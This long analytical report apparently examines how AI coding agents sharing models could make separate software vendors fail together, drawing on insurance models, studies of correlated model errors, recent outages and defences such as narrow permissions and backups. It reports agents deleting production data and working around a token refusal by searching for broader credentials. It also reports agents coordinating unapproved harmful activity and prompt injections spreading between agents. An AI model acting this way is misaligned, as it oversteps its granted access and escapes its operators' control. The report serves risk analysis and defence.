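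This part of the theory seems less relevant to ordinary vendor errors than the common shock does, because a mistaken deletion doesn't copy itself. To spread, a failure needs something that can travel, such as a stolen token or a shortcut that other agents imitate, as the cheating agents did in Vaid's experiments. The threshold of exactly 1 also comes from a very large network with random connections, while real supplier networks have hubs. Nagaraj and Lee expect other networks to have a threshold too, but at a different value.

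Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents can create a common risk without having a model in common. If each agent adds a fraction λ of the others' average harm to its own, the average harm is 1/(1 − λ) times what it would otherwise be: 1.1 times if λ is 0.1, and 2.5 times if it is 0.6. If agents defer to each other more when conditions are bad, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture, they all get worse together, even if each runs on a different model. Such deference would matter mostly inside one vendor, since agents at competing vendors have little reason to consult each other.

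### How the length of an outage changes the total

When firms fail separately, long and short outages balance out. In a joint failure, they all share one outage, and its length may be the biggest uncertainty. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) includes this in a model of accumulation risk, an insurer's risk that one event produces claims on many policies at once. The model concerns cloud companies, but a software vendor's outage would work the same way.

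One firm's loss depends on three lengths of time: T, the days the service is down; U, the days before the firm's backup plan starts working; and V, the days the firm needs to return to normal once the service is back. Their formula can be written as

$$L = a\,[\,T - (1-b)(T-U)_+\,] + \frac{a\,[\,1-(1-b)\,\varepsilon\,]\,V}{2}$$

Here a is the loss per day without a backup, and b is the share of that loss that remains with the backup running. The term (T − U)₊ is the number of days the backup runs, or zero if the service returns before the backup starts. The switch ε is 1 if the backup starts before the service returns and 0 otherwise. The last part is halved because the loss shrinks steadily to zero during the recovery.

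The rental office loses $2,400 of margin a day when the service is down. In this example, the outage lasts three days and the office needs two more to return to normal, losing the equivalent of one full day's margin over those two days. Without a backup plan, it loses $2,400 × (3 + 1) = $9,600. With a plan that starts after one day and cuts the loss from then on to 40% of what it would have been, the office loses 1.8 days' margin during the outage and 0.4 during the recovery, for a total of $5,280.

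Lopez and Nkameni apply the model to 5,000 hypothetical small and medium-sized firms and five cloud companies. In the model, outages last two days on average, and a firm with a working backup still bears 30% to 50% of the loss. A fifth of the firms have no usable backup plan, and the rest take 2.1 days on average to start theirs. Lopez and Nkameni based many of these values on a 2018 report from the insurance market Lloyd's.

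In the version where an outage is equally likely to end at any moment, the average loss was €5,860. Backups that started in time cut the loss by close to half. Those outages averaged 2.8 days and lost about €5,300, whereas by the model's formula a 2.8-day outage without a backup would cost roughly €9,900. Where no backup started, the average loss was about €6,200, even though those outages averaged only 1.4 days. They were shorter because a backup starts only if an outage lasts long enough.

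Slow backups are the bigger problem in this setup. Although 80% of the firms have a plan, only about 39% of outages last long enough for the plan to start. A rental office that keeps a printed list of tomorrow's bookings can start working by hand within minutes, so its U is close to zero.

In the same version of the model, about 5% of outages last more than six days. If ten unrelated firms have outages in a year, one of those outages might last that long. But if 1,000 firms share a vendor and it has an outage, there is about a 5% chance that all of them are down for more than six days. So even knowing exactly how many firms a joint failure would hit wouldn't be enough to predict its cost well.

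The model probably understates the worst cases because it treats backups as independent of one another and of the outage. Lopez and Nkameni recount that some customers of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, had their backups in the building that burned down in 2021. If a firm's backup depends on the same supplier as its live system, U may be infinite just when T is long.

The paper then calculates how an insurer should divide its business among clients of the five cloud companies. The method penalizes variation in ordinary years and losses in a year when one company fails for all its clients, while requiring a given level of expected profit. The best split is unequal and changes with the profit target and the length of outages. In most versions, the largest share goes to clients of the least reliable company, which has an 81% chance of an interruption each year.

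This result follows from the model setting premiums in proportion to expected losses, which makes riskier clients more profitable. A mix of clients that suits the insurer may therefore not indicate what would protect the firms. The penalty for large failures also counts the losses from each company's failure separately and adds them up. If all five failures were equally damaging, the total would be the same whether every client used one company or clients were spread over five. Only the penalty for ordinary variation would then favor spreading clients out. The model also has no scenario in which all five companies fail together.

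### When one supplier can move an economy

Economists long assumed that trouble at a single firm or industry couldn't cause swings in a whole economy. With n independent industries of similar size, good and bad luck cancel out, and the economy's volatility shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The same arithmetic gives the 1,000 separate servers their small standard deviation.

Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that shocks to individual industries may not cancel out when industries buy from each other. In their simplest example, one industry supplies all the others. A shock to that supplier reaches every other industry, however many there are, so the volatility doesn't vanish. The structure is the same when 1,000 clients depend on one vendor.

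If every industry relies equally on all the others, shocks still average out at the usual rate, even though everything is connected. The risk depends on how much more industries rely on some suppliers than on others, which a count of connections doesn't show. For vertical SaaS, this supports measuring vendors' market shares and hidden dependencies rather than counting vendors.

Indirect suppliers, such as a hosting provider that serves hundreds of vendors, matter as well. Acemoglu and colleagues measure how much an industry supplies to other industries that are themselves important suppliers. In US data for 1997, this measure was more unevenly distributed across industries than direct supply. They estimate that as the economy is divided into more industries, volatility shrinks more slowly than 1/n^0.15, where n is the number of industries. With 100 times as many industries, volatility would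 fall tenfold under the old argument, but by about half at most under this estimate.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi found in *The Network Origins of Large Economic Downturns* that supplier links can raise the likelihood of a large downturn "from infinitesimal to substantial", even if extreme shocks to single industries are rare.

A failure at a large vendor can visibly reduce sales across its own trade. Wards estimated that the CDK attack cut June's annualized car sales by 600,000, almost 4% of the national total. The theory doesn't imply that a car rental vendor could cause a recession, because its clients are a tiny part of the economy and the theory describes changes in productivity, not a lost weekend. But it may understate losses over such short periods, because it assumes firms can replace one input with another, which they can hardly do with a booking system on a Saturday morning.

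### Which numbers anyone could measure

Several inputs to these models can be collected for vertical SaaS. Vendors know how many clients they have and which suppliers they use. They also know how many client firms each database serves and which databases an agent's passwords can open, so they could work out the blast radius before a failure. A survey of client firms after an outage could measure how soon they started working by hand and how long they took to recover.

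The chance that a single vendor fails is harder to measure, but it can be done. If 1,000 vendors reported their serious failures for a year and ten had failed, the true annual rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%. Separating the failures that agents caused from the rest would take data from more years or more vendors.

Researchers could also estimate how strongly ordinary outages coincide. Suppose 100 vendors each have an outage in one week of the year on average. If the outages are independent, the number of vendors affected per week has a standard deviation of about 1.4. A standard deviation of 3.3 would imply a correlation of about 0.05 between vendors. Researchers could detect a difference that large with a year or two of outage logs. But the logs would mostly record short hosting problems, which may be of little use for estimating how likely agents at different vendors are to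 delete data in the same week.

The probability of a shock severe enough to bring down all the vendors can't be measured yet. At 95% confidence, ten years without one would rule out only an annual chance above about 26%. Showing that the chance is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without one, and agents change a good deal in a single year. Nagaraj and Lee face the same problem, since there may have been one such event in history or none. More data of the same kind also wouldn't distinguish a common shock from a fault that spread between agents, because both look like many failures at once.

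The worst-case results depend heavily on the annual chance of a common shock. If a shock could take down 1,000 firms together, a 0.01% chance adds about 10 firms to the average number down in the worst 1% of years. A 0.1% chance adds about 100, and a 0.5% chance adds about 500. Nagaraj and Lee recommend trying a range of values instead of relying on a single estimate, which seems right for a probability that could be off by a factor of 50.

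## Whether shared AI models make separate vendors fail together

A vendor of dealership software and a vendor of dental software have different clients, databases and programmers, but both may use the same coding agent running on the same model. The agent is then likely to make the same mistake at both vendors in the same kind of situation. If that situation arises at one vendor in March and at the other in October, they fail seven months apart. For them to fail together, an event such as a faulty model update usually has to reach both at about the same time.

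Suppose each of two vendors has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. If they fail independently, both fail in the same week about once in 130,000 years. If a shared tendency doubles each vendor's chance to 4%, both fail in the same week about once in 32,500 years, which is still negligible. A trigger that takes down both vendors once in 1,000 years is a much larger risk.

Among 1,000 vendors, some failures will fall in the same week by chance. If each vendor independently has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, about three weeks a year will have two or more failures. At 4%, about nine weeks will. Two or more failures in one week are therefore weak evidence of a common cause.

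### Events that could reach many vendors at once

An outage at a model provider is probably the mildest trigger for client firms, because a stopped agent can't delete anything. But the software that vendors use to switch between providers can cause its own problems. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a stress test of a gateway, a program that passes agents' requests to several model providers. When a provider returned a brief error, all 100 agents in the test retried at the same fixed interval, which can overload a service just as it recovers. In the most severe gateway failures, the gateway silently corrupted the content of messages while still passing its health checks. An agent that acts on a corrupted reply could do more harm than one that gets no reply.

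A changed model is more worrying than an unavailable one because the agents keep working. In 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o to be more flattering and agreeable, then reversed the update a week later after many people found the model sycophantic. Trout and colleagues cite this as a deliberate change that turned out badly. It shows that a provider can misjudge a change that affects a great many users at once. The example doesn't involve agents damaging live systems, although a more agreeable agent might conceivably be quicker to carry out a careless instruction.

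A dangerous update would harm vendors at different times, because each agent first has to reach a task in which the new behavior does damage. If that happens once every 30 days on average at each vendor, about 21% of vendors will have had a failure if the provider withdraws the update after a week, and about 3% if it does so after a day. Retiring an old model could have a similar effect, since many vendors would have to move to a new one at about the same time.

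Attackers or programming errors can also compromise a coding tool or a package (ready-made code that many programs include). Trout and colleagues describe a flaw that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce and could have leaked customer records. Researchers have also demonstrated prompt injections (text that makes an agent follow an outsider's instructions) that spread from agent to agent. Researchers found most of these weaknesses before anyone exploited them at scale. Outside AI, NotPetya and the Kaseya ransomware have already done serious damage by spreading through business software that many firms trusted.

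The remaining trigger is a newly found flaw in widely used software. Every vendor that uses the software has to install a patch, and some may break their systems by rushing.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong answers, pairs of the 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs of the 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

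Using models from different companies gave little protection against shared errors. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, pairs from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about two percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, regardless of who made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

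In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) also argue that the number of providers is a poor guide to whether models fail independently. They measured how much structure two models' answers have in common by how well a program could compress the answers together. Among 38 models on ten benchmarks, pairs with less in common shared somewhat fewer wrong answers. When models voted in groups of five, groups chosen for this kind of difference gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups not chosen this way.

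Some of the overlap in models' errors may arise only because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of error on the easy half of the questions and a 50% chance on the hard half, so it is wrong 30% of the time overall. Two models that err independently on each question would both be wrong on 13% of questions, more than the 9% found by multiplying their overall error rates, because their errors fall mostly on the hard half.

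Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusted for question difficulty in data from the same two leaderboards. The excess agreement shrank substantially and became slightly negative for some pairs of models. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if nearly all the models share a flaw, the questions that expose it look hard and the correction hides the flaw. When they compared OpenAI's models only with each other, the excess agreement nearly vanished, and it grew again as they added other companies' models. They could not tell whether the models on Helm are independent or so alike that the method fails.

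Which explanation is right matters little to a client firm, since its vendor's agent fails either way. It matters more to a vendor thinking of changing providers, because a new model might not share the old one's flaw but would still struggle with a situation that is hard for every model.

Writing programs is closer to a vendor's work than answering quiz questions is. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. About 66% of the pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. The share was 72% for edge cases, such as the largest input a program must accept.

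Letting five programs from a mix of models vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain. Stronger models failed in more distinctive ways here, but Kim and colleagues found that they made more similar mistakes, so it is unclear whether better models will make vendors' failures more alike.

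The closest test of coding agents repeats a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defense program and often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five agent products running 23 models. They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 trial cases and ran each on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs.

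Using another programming language didn't prevent programs from failing together. In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed on the same input for 419 of the 429 inputs, so at least 399 inputs caused shared failures in all three. Many of the faulty programs drew the circle that passes through three points, when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

The programs still differed enough to be useful as checks on each other. A majority vote among three of them cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Human programmers in the original experiment also made some of the same mistakes as each other, so vendors that stopped using agents wouldn't have fully independent failures either.

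Forecasting tests have found strong correlations too. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Surprising events would cause some of this correlation even among models that had nothing in common, for the reason Jo and colleagues give.

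### From the same question to the same week

In all of these experiments, every model gets the same questions or tasks. The dental vendor and the dealership vendor normally give their agents different tasks on different days. For a particular hazard, such as a misplaced password for the live database, the chance that both fail in a given week is

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \Pr(\text{both meet the hazard}) \times \Pr(\text{both agents err} \mid \text{both meet it})$$

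The experiments on correlated errors provide evidence only about the last term, the chance that both agents err when both meet the hazard. If each agent errs in 20% of such cases, two agents that err independently will both err in 4% of them, and two that always behave identically will both err in 20%. At that error rate, sharing a model raises the last term at most fivefold.

Timing can make a much larger difference. If each vendor meets the hazard in 1% of weeks, independently of the other, both meet it in 0.01% of weeks. If the hazard instead comes from changes at their hosting provider that always expose both vendors at once, both meet it in 1% of weeks, which is 100 times as often.

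A shared false input can make many AI agents err at the same time, as an experiment with simulated stock traders shows. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to replace traders who bought and sold at random. When the agents had accurate information, prices followed the stock's true value more closely as the share of AI traders grew. The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

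In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues looked at the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. This part was more strongly correlated among more capable models, but whether models came from the same provider made no significant difference. The researchers leave open whether these results hold outside financial markets. For vendors, an equivalent of the false commentary might be an error in a hosting provider's instructions that agents at hundreds of vendors read on the same day.

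Agents that communicate can also cause each other to fail in the same way. Tieman and Markou mention the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of agents coordinated harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of the agents refused. But agents at a dental vendor and a dealership vendor would normally have no way to contact each other.

Tests of agents that use tools suggest that many models share some of the same failures. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), many models responded to ambiguous requests with a plausible action when they should have asked for clarification, and stronger models didn't necessarily ask more often. The PocketOS agent's guess about the storage volume looks like the same failure. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) found that a model's typical failures stayed much the same in three agent frameworks. Stronger models tended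 to leave out necessary tool calls, while weaker ones tended to make wrong calls. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which analyzed 1,244 failures, also found specific errors that persisted when the model version or the software around it changed.

None of these tests measures whether failures at separate companies coincide. The replications by Wang and colleagues suggested that how a vendor sets up its systems may matter more than which model it uses. Two vendors that use different agents but leave the same kind of password exposed may therefore share more risk than two that use the same agent with different permissions.

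### The monoculture argument

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's identical crops. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a sudden shock comparable to a crop disease.

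In their model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the first firm hires the algorithm's top choice and the second firm hires the next candidate on the list. If the second firm ranked the candidates itself, it might spot a good one that the algorithm had underrated.

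The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list must be better on average than the second name on that list. Second, a firm must do better on average when the competitor choosing before it uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own judgment and that each firm is better off using, whatever the other does. Yet both firms would make better hires on average if neither used it.

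This result depends on the firms competing for the same candidates, so it doesn't apply directly to a dental vendor and a dealership vendor. One vendor's use of an agent doesn't make it work less well for the other. But the vendors have a similar incentive problem. Each sensibly picks the agent that works best for its own business and has little reason to consider the extra harm to the public if both fail at once.

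A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), calculates the largest possible loss of overall welfare in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk even there. Individual applicants can still lose badly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% when rankings were random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, and any sensible ranking would have placed them low.

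### The outages of November 2026

A run of large outages in the United States in November 2026 led many people to suspect a common cause, and some blamed AI agents. The table combines details from Deutscher (2026), *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, and Walker (2026), *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*.

| Date | Organization | What happened | Cause given at the time |
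|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft | E-mail service down for nearly a day | Two bugs, one of them three months old, plus high traffic and reduced server capacity |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Nationwide ground stop and over 12,000 canceled flights | A router problem and a flood of network traffic on old equipment |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Delayed bank transactions | An internal software bug |
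| November 16 | United Airlines | Pilots' applications down for 30 minutes | A technology problem |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified network down | An unspecified technical problem |

None of these explanations involves an agent's error, but AI may have contributed indirectly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that banks and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed patches for flaws found by AI models had caused the outages. The article relies on a Washington Sun report with three unnamed sources. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked the NSA and bank outages to badly installed patches.

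The number of patches has grown. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully.

Other experts thought the outages were mostly coincidence. Liz Fong-Jones, of the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and were a kind of cascading failure that has existed for decades. The security technologist Bruce Schneier pointed out that people see patterns whether or not they exist. Administration officials also said the outages were not connected.

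Downdetector, a site where people report that a service isn't working, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days through November 16, the highest weekly total in a year. Yet the past 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. Reports can rise while major outages fall because the number of reports depends on how many people notice each problem. A failure of an e-mail service with 450 million users can easily produce more reports than failures at a hundred rental software vendors.

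Neither figure is strong evidence about a common cause. Every year has a highest week, and if major outages happen at random, averaging five a month, about one month in four has three or fewer. The explanations for individual outages are more informative. Rushed patching is a plausible cause at the banks and the NSA, but it fits poorly with Microsoft's three-month-old bug or the FAA's router.

Even where patching caused the failures, the organizations may have installed different patches for different flaws. The rush to patch would then raise everyone's risk during the same months without making them fail on the same day. If it tripled every vendor's risk for two months of the year, two vendors would fail in the same week only about 30% more often than if the same total risk were spread evenly over the year. A single faulty patch that all of them installed on the same morning would be far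 more dangerous, as CrowdStrike's update showed.

The banks and the NSA could largely settle the question by publishing which patches they installed, when they installed them, and whether similar systems without those patches kept working. For now, the November outages support the idea that AI can make failures more frequent by speeding up the discovery of flaws, but they don't show that organizations failed together because they used the same model.

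A small rental software vendor with ten programmers may need to install many of the same patches as a bank, without the bank's thousands of staff. Waiting is risky because attackers can use AI to find the same flaws. Steinhauer expects the number of new flaws to peak and then decline as organizations fix the underlying problems.

### What makes joint failures less likely

Trout and colleagues note that each provider offers several model families, such as fast small models and slower reasoning models, which fail in different ways. A bad update to one family may therefore leave many of the provider's clients unaffected. But the experiments on correlated errors suggest that using models from different companies helps less than one might hope.

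A fallback provider helps only with outages. But if most vendors chose the same one, a large outage could send all their agents to it at once and overload it.

Differences in permissions and surrounding software probably do more to limit joint failures. Suppose a bad update makes agents at 100 vendors attempt the same deletion, and each vendor's setup has an independent 20% chance of letting it through. About 20 vendors would then lose data instead of 100. But unrelated faults would practically never cause 20 failures in one week, so varied setups reduce the size of the joint failure but don't prevent it.

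Fast repair gives a fault less time to reach vendors. Trout and colleagues call rapid patching an underappreciated benefit because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, which gives hidden flaws less time to accumulate. But vendors that install every fix on the day it appears will also all install the faulty ones that day.

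## Measures that limit the damage

A vendor, its hosting provider and a client firm can each limit the harm from an agent's error, but at different points. Narrow permissions can keep a wrong command from running, while a printed list of bookings helps only once the error has reached the rental counter. The table lists the measures in the order an error would reach them, from the agent to the customer.

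| Measure | Where it acts | What it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived permissions | Between the agent and the live system | Number of failures and of firms hit; to some extent, joint failures |
| Approval by a person | Between the agent and the live system | Number of failures |
| Client groups and staged release | Between the live system and the client firms | Number of firms hit |
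| Delayed deletion | At the hosting provider, after the command | Length of the outage |
| Separate backups and restore drills | At the vendor, after the loss | Length of the outage and amount of lost data |
| Exports, paper forms, second card reader | At the client firm | Time during which the firm can't work |
| Portable data and escrow | Across the trade | Length of the very longest outages |
| Second supplier | Across the trade | Length of the outage and, if it is truly separate, the chance of joint failure |

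### Permissions and approvals

Jarmak recommends that an agent's everyday account should only be able to read. To change something, the agent gets a separate, short-lived permission for one action on one target. An agent looking into a failed release could read the logs and propose going back to the previous version, but it couldn't make that change until a person or a separate program approved it.

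An agent's read access can stay fairly broad. Jarmak cites one company whose agents made decisions on incomplete information because they could see too little. But an agent can leak whatever it can read, so it probably shouldn't have access to customers' license details.

Some hosting providers let a vendor create API tokens that cannot delete storage volumes. DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens*, for example, lists separate permissions for viewing, creating and deleting volumes. Railway's ordinary tokens have no such limits, and even the narrowest can delete volumes in its own environment, according to The Daily WTF, a site about programming mistakes.

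One user accidentally ran into OAuth, Railway's stricter scheme for outside apps. brezzy1337's *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability* describes a token that could create services but not delete them. A Railway employee explained that it was an OAuth token without the admin level that deletion requires, and that a personal token skips this check. An agent that met the same refusal might search the machine for a personal token, much as the PocketOS agent did.

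Railway tells agents to choose the token with the narrowest scope that can do the task, and its OAuth tokens expire after an hour. An agent that finds one in a forgotten file a month later can't use it. Expiry gives little protection against an agent that is already using a valid token, because a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, can finish long before the token expires.

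Approval by a person has to happen somewhere the agent can't access. Making the user type a volume's name before deleting it may stop a distracted person, but an agent can send the name with the command. A prompt on an engineer's phone would work better.

Approval requests also have to be rare. If a vendor's agents send 200 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, an engineer would spend 100 minutes a day on them. Jarmak warns that a stream of nearly identical requests trains reviewers to approve by reflex. If only deletions and password changes need approval, there may be two or three requests a week, and the reviewer might read each one.

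The evidence for these limits comes mostly from individual incidents, and Jarmak found no controlled comparison of them. The laboratory replications by Wang and colleagues come closest to one, because removing the hazard in those replications prevented nearly all of the harm.

### Railway's changes after April 2026

Within about a week of the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its programming interface to match its dashboard. If a program deletes a volume through the interface, the data can now be recovered for 48 hours, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also delays deleting the volume's backups. Abdelwahab promised only that Railway would review how users create tokens, so that the access each token gives is obvious.

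Railway's documentation page *Public API* warns that an account token can do anything its owner can. Railway's *Access groups*, which describes a newer feature for larger customers, notes that a workspace token still reaches every project in the workspace. A stray token like the one at PocketOS could therefore still delete a live volume, but the vendor would have two days to undo the deletion.

A two-day delay before permanent deletion is long enough when the deletion stops the service, because someone will notice within minutes, but it is short for data that nobody opens every day. Suppose an agent deletes a volume of old rental contracts at 6 pm on a Friday. The delay ends at 6 pm on Sunday, 14 hours before the staff return at 8 am on Monday. Railway e-mails a link for restoring the volume, but this helps only if someone reads it before the delay ends.

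After it mistakenly deleted many clients' sites in 2022, Atlassian planned to wait 14 days before permanently deleting a site. It would suspend the site at the start of that period, so users would lose access and probably complain while Atlassian could still reverse a mistake.

Railway's delay doesn't cover every command that destroys data. On May 7, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after accidentally replacing a live volume. The reply on Railway's forum said that a deleted volume has the 48-hour grace period, but that there was "no path forward" if the user had wiped the volume instead. According to Railway's *Backups*, wiping a volume still deletes all its backups.

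### When the data disappears inside the database

In early May 2026, a children's science education business in Atlantic Canada lost its bookings, customer details and financial records. In the post *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the user docrocket-mad explained that a command inside the database had deleted them. The post doesn't mention an agent. The user had read that Railway keeps copies of every volume in case of disaster, and asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS had received.

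Railway couldn't restore the user's records. Its systems can detect and reverse the deletion of a whole volume, which is what the agent had done at PocketOS. In this case, the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command from its owner. The user still had a copy of the raw database files and was trying to rebuild the records from the database's log.

docrocket-mad also argued that Railway's account of the PocketOS recovery had given the impression of more protection than Railway provides. That seems fair. An agent that clears out canceled bookings works inside the database, so a vendor relying on delayed deletion would have no protection if the agent cleared out too much.

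Railway has since added a better recovery tool for Postgres, a widely used database program. Point-in-time recovery, which Railway dates to May 15, lets a vendor rebuild the database as it stood at any moment in roughly the past four weeks, such as the minute before a bad command. But the vendor has to turn it on beforehand. On September 3, pernorrgren reported in *Volume data loss* that the main tables of a live course app were empty. Nobody had set up backups, and Railway could not recover any of the data.

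The next table draws mainly on Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* and shows which protection would help with which loss.

| Loss | 48-hour delay | Snapshots at the host | Point-in-time recovery | Copy at another company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume deleted, noticed the same day | Helps | Not needed | Not needed | Helps, but the copy is older |
| Volume deleted, noticed after three days | Too late | Gone | No help | Helps |
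| Tables deleted inside the database | No help | Help, but with up to a day's loss if daily | Helps, with almost no loss | Helps, but the copy is older |
| Host unreachable for eight hours | No help | Out of reach | Out of reach | Helps if the vendor has servers elsewhere |

### Separate backups and restore drills

A backup protects against an agent's mistake only if the agent can't delete the backup too. Jarmak advises that no password the agent can reach should let it delete or overwrite backups, or shorten the time the vendor keeps them. This includes indirect routes, such as an account that can give itself more rights.

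UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, needed its separate backups in May 2024 after a human mistake, not an AI agent's error, led Google's software to delete part of its systems. Google staff had left a field blank when setting up those systems a year earlier, so the software gave the systems a one-year term and deleted them when it ended, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024).

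UniSuper had duplicate systems in two places, which would have protected it against a fire at one of them, but the deletion removed both. Backups with another provider limited the data loss, according to UniSuper (2024). Recovery still took several days of round-the-clock work.

Backups can also stop working without anyone noticing. During an emergency in January 2017, staff at GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code, found their regular backups seemed to be producing files of only a few bytes. The staff suspected the backup program was the wrong version (GitLab, 2017). Voss writes that the program had sent failure alerts, but that the receiving mail system had silently rejected them for months.

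A restore drill would catch both faults. Railway recommends loading a backup into an empty database, comparing the number of records with the number in the live database, and checking a few recent entries. The vendor should also record how long the restore took and how old the backup was, since a restore loses any bookings made after the backup. If 500 client firms each take 12 bookings a day and the vendor makes one backup a day, a restore will lose about 3,000 bookings on average.

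Recovery drills also have to resemble the failures they prepare for. Before its 2022 outage, Atlassian regularly tested its backups and could restore a single client's site, but it had no process for restoring hundreds at once. It estimated that its first method would have taken three weeks to restore everyone. If its faster second method had been ready before the outage, the last clients might have had their sites back more than a week sooner.

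Atlassian (2022) committed to quarterly recovery exercises. By that November, teams had talked through several disasters and planned a hands-on restoration with fake sites. The company's updates don't include recovery times from before and after the exercises, so it's unclear how much the exercises helped.

Much of the other support for drills is expert opinion. For example, *Reflections on UniSuper's Google Cloud Meltdown*, by the consulting firm Capco, recommends frequent tests and three copies of data on two types of storage, with one copy off site or with a third party. The GitLab and UniSuper cases fit this advice, but they don't show how many hours a drill saves on average.

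### What one rental office can do

A client firm can't change its vendor's passwords or backups. It can make sure that the clerk has something to work with when the screen goes blank. For the 40-car office, three preparations would cover most of the need:

- A daily export. Every night, the office automatically saves a file with the next month's bookings, customers' names and phone numbers, agreed rates and paid deposits. The file has to be on the office's own laptop, not behind the vendor's login. It should leave out license scans, which a thief could misuse.
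- A paper procedure. The office keeps blank contracts, a rate card and a board that shows which cars are out and when they are due back. Someone has the job of typing everything in afterwards.
- A second way to take payment. A card reader from a different payments company, working over the phone network, would do. The owner should check that it can hold a deposit as well as take a payment.

Suppose the setup takes six hours and lasts three years, which averages two hours a year. If a monthly test takes ten minutes, that adds two hours a year, and if printing the next day's bookings takes a minute a day, that adds about six. At $30 an hour, the work costs about $300 a year. The card reader adds $40 a year, bringing the plan's total to about $340 a year.

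In the earlier three-day example, working by hand saved the office $2,700. If the vendor also loses its data, a good export might cut the rework from 200 hours to 40 and save another $4,800. Together, the preparations would save $7,500, reducing the loss from $11,400 to $3,900. With a 2% chance of such a failure each year, they would save an average of $150 a year, less than half their cost.

Savings during ordinary outages have to cover the rest of the cost. Working by hand saves about $900 in a one-day outage, so the plan pays for itself if the office has one about every five years. Without the daily printing, the cost falls to $160, and the savings from serious failures alone nearly cover it. The office can still print the list from its laptop when an outage starts, if the power is on. An owner who is short of cash might pay for the full plan anyway, because a sudden loss of $11,400 could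 close the business.

All of this assumes that the export works. Suppose it stopped in March, when the vendor changed its file format, and nobody noticed. Several steps then fail on the day of the outage:

- The clerk doesn't know who is coming, and so can't call customers or set cars aside.
- The office has to take each customer's word for the agreed rate and the deposit.
- Staff have nothing to compare with the restored data, so the rework is back to 200 hours.

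The blank contracts, the board and the card reader still work, so the office can serve walk-in customers and anyone with a confirmation e-mail. If this saves 20% of the margin instead of half, the loss is $10,320, and the plan saves only $1,080 instead of $7,500. For the monthly test, the clerk could open the latest file with the internet off, then reconnect and compare the next day's pickups in the file with those on the vendor's screen.

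### Portable data and escrow

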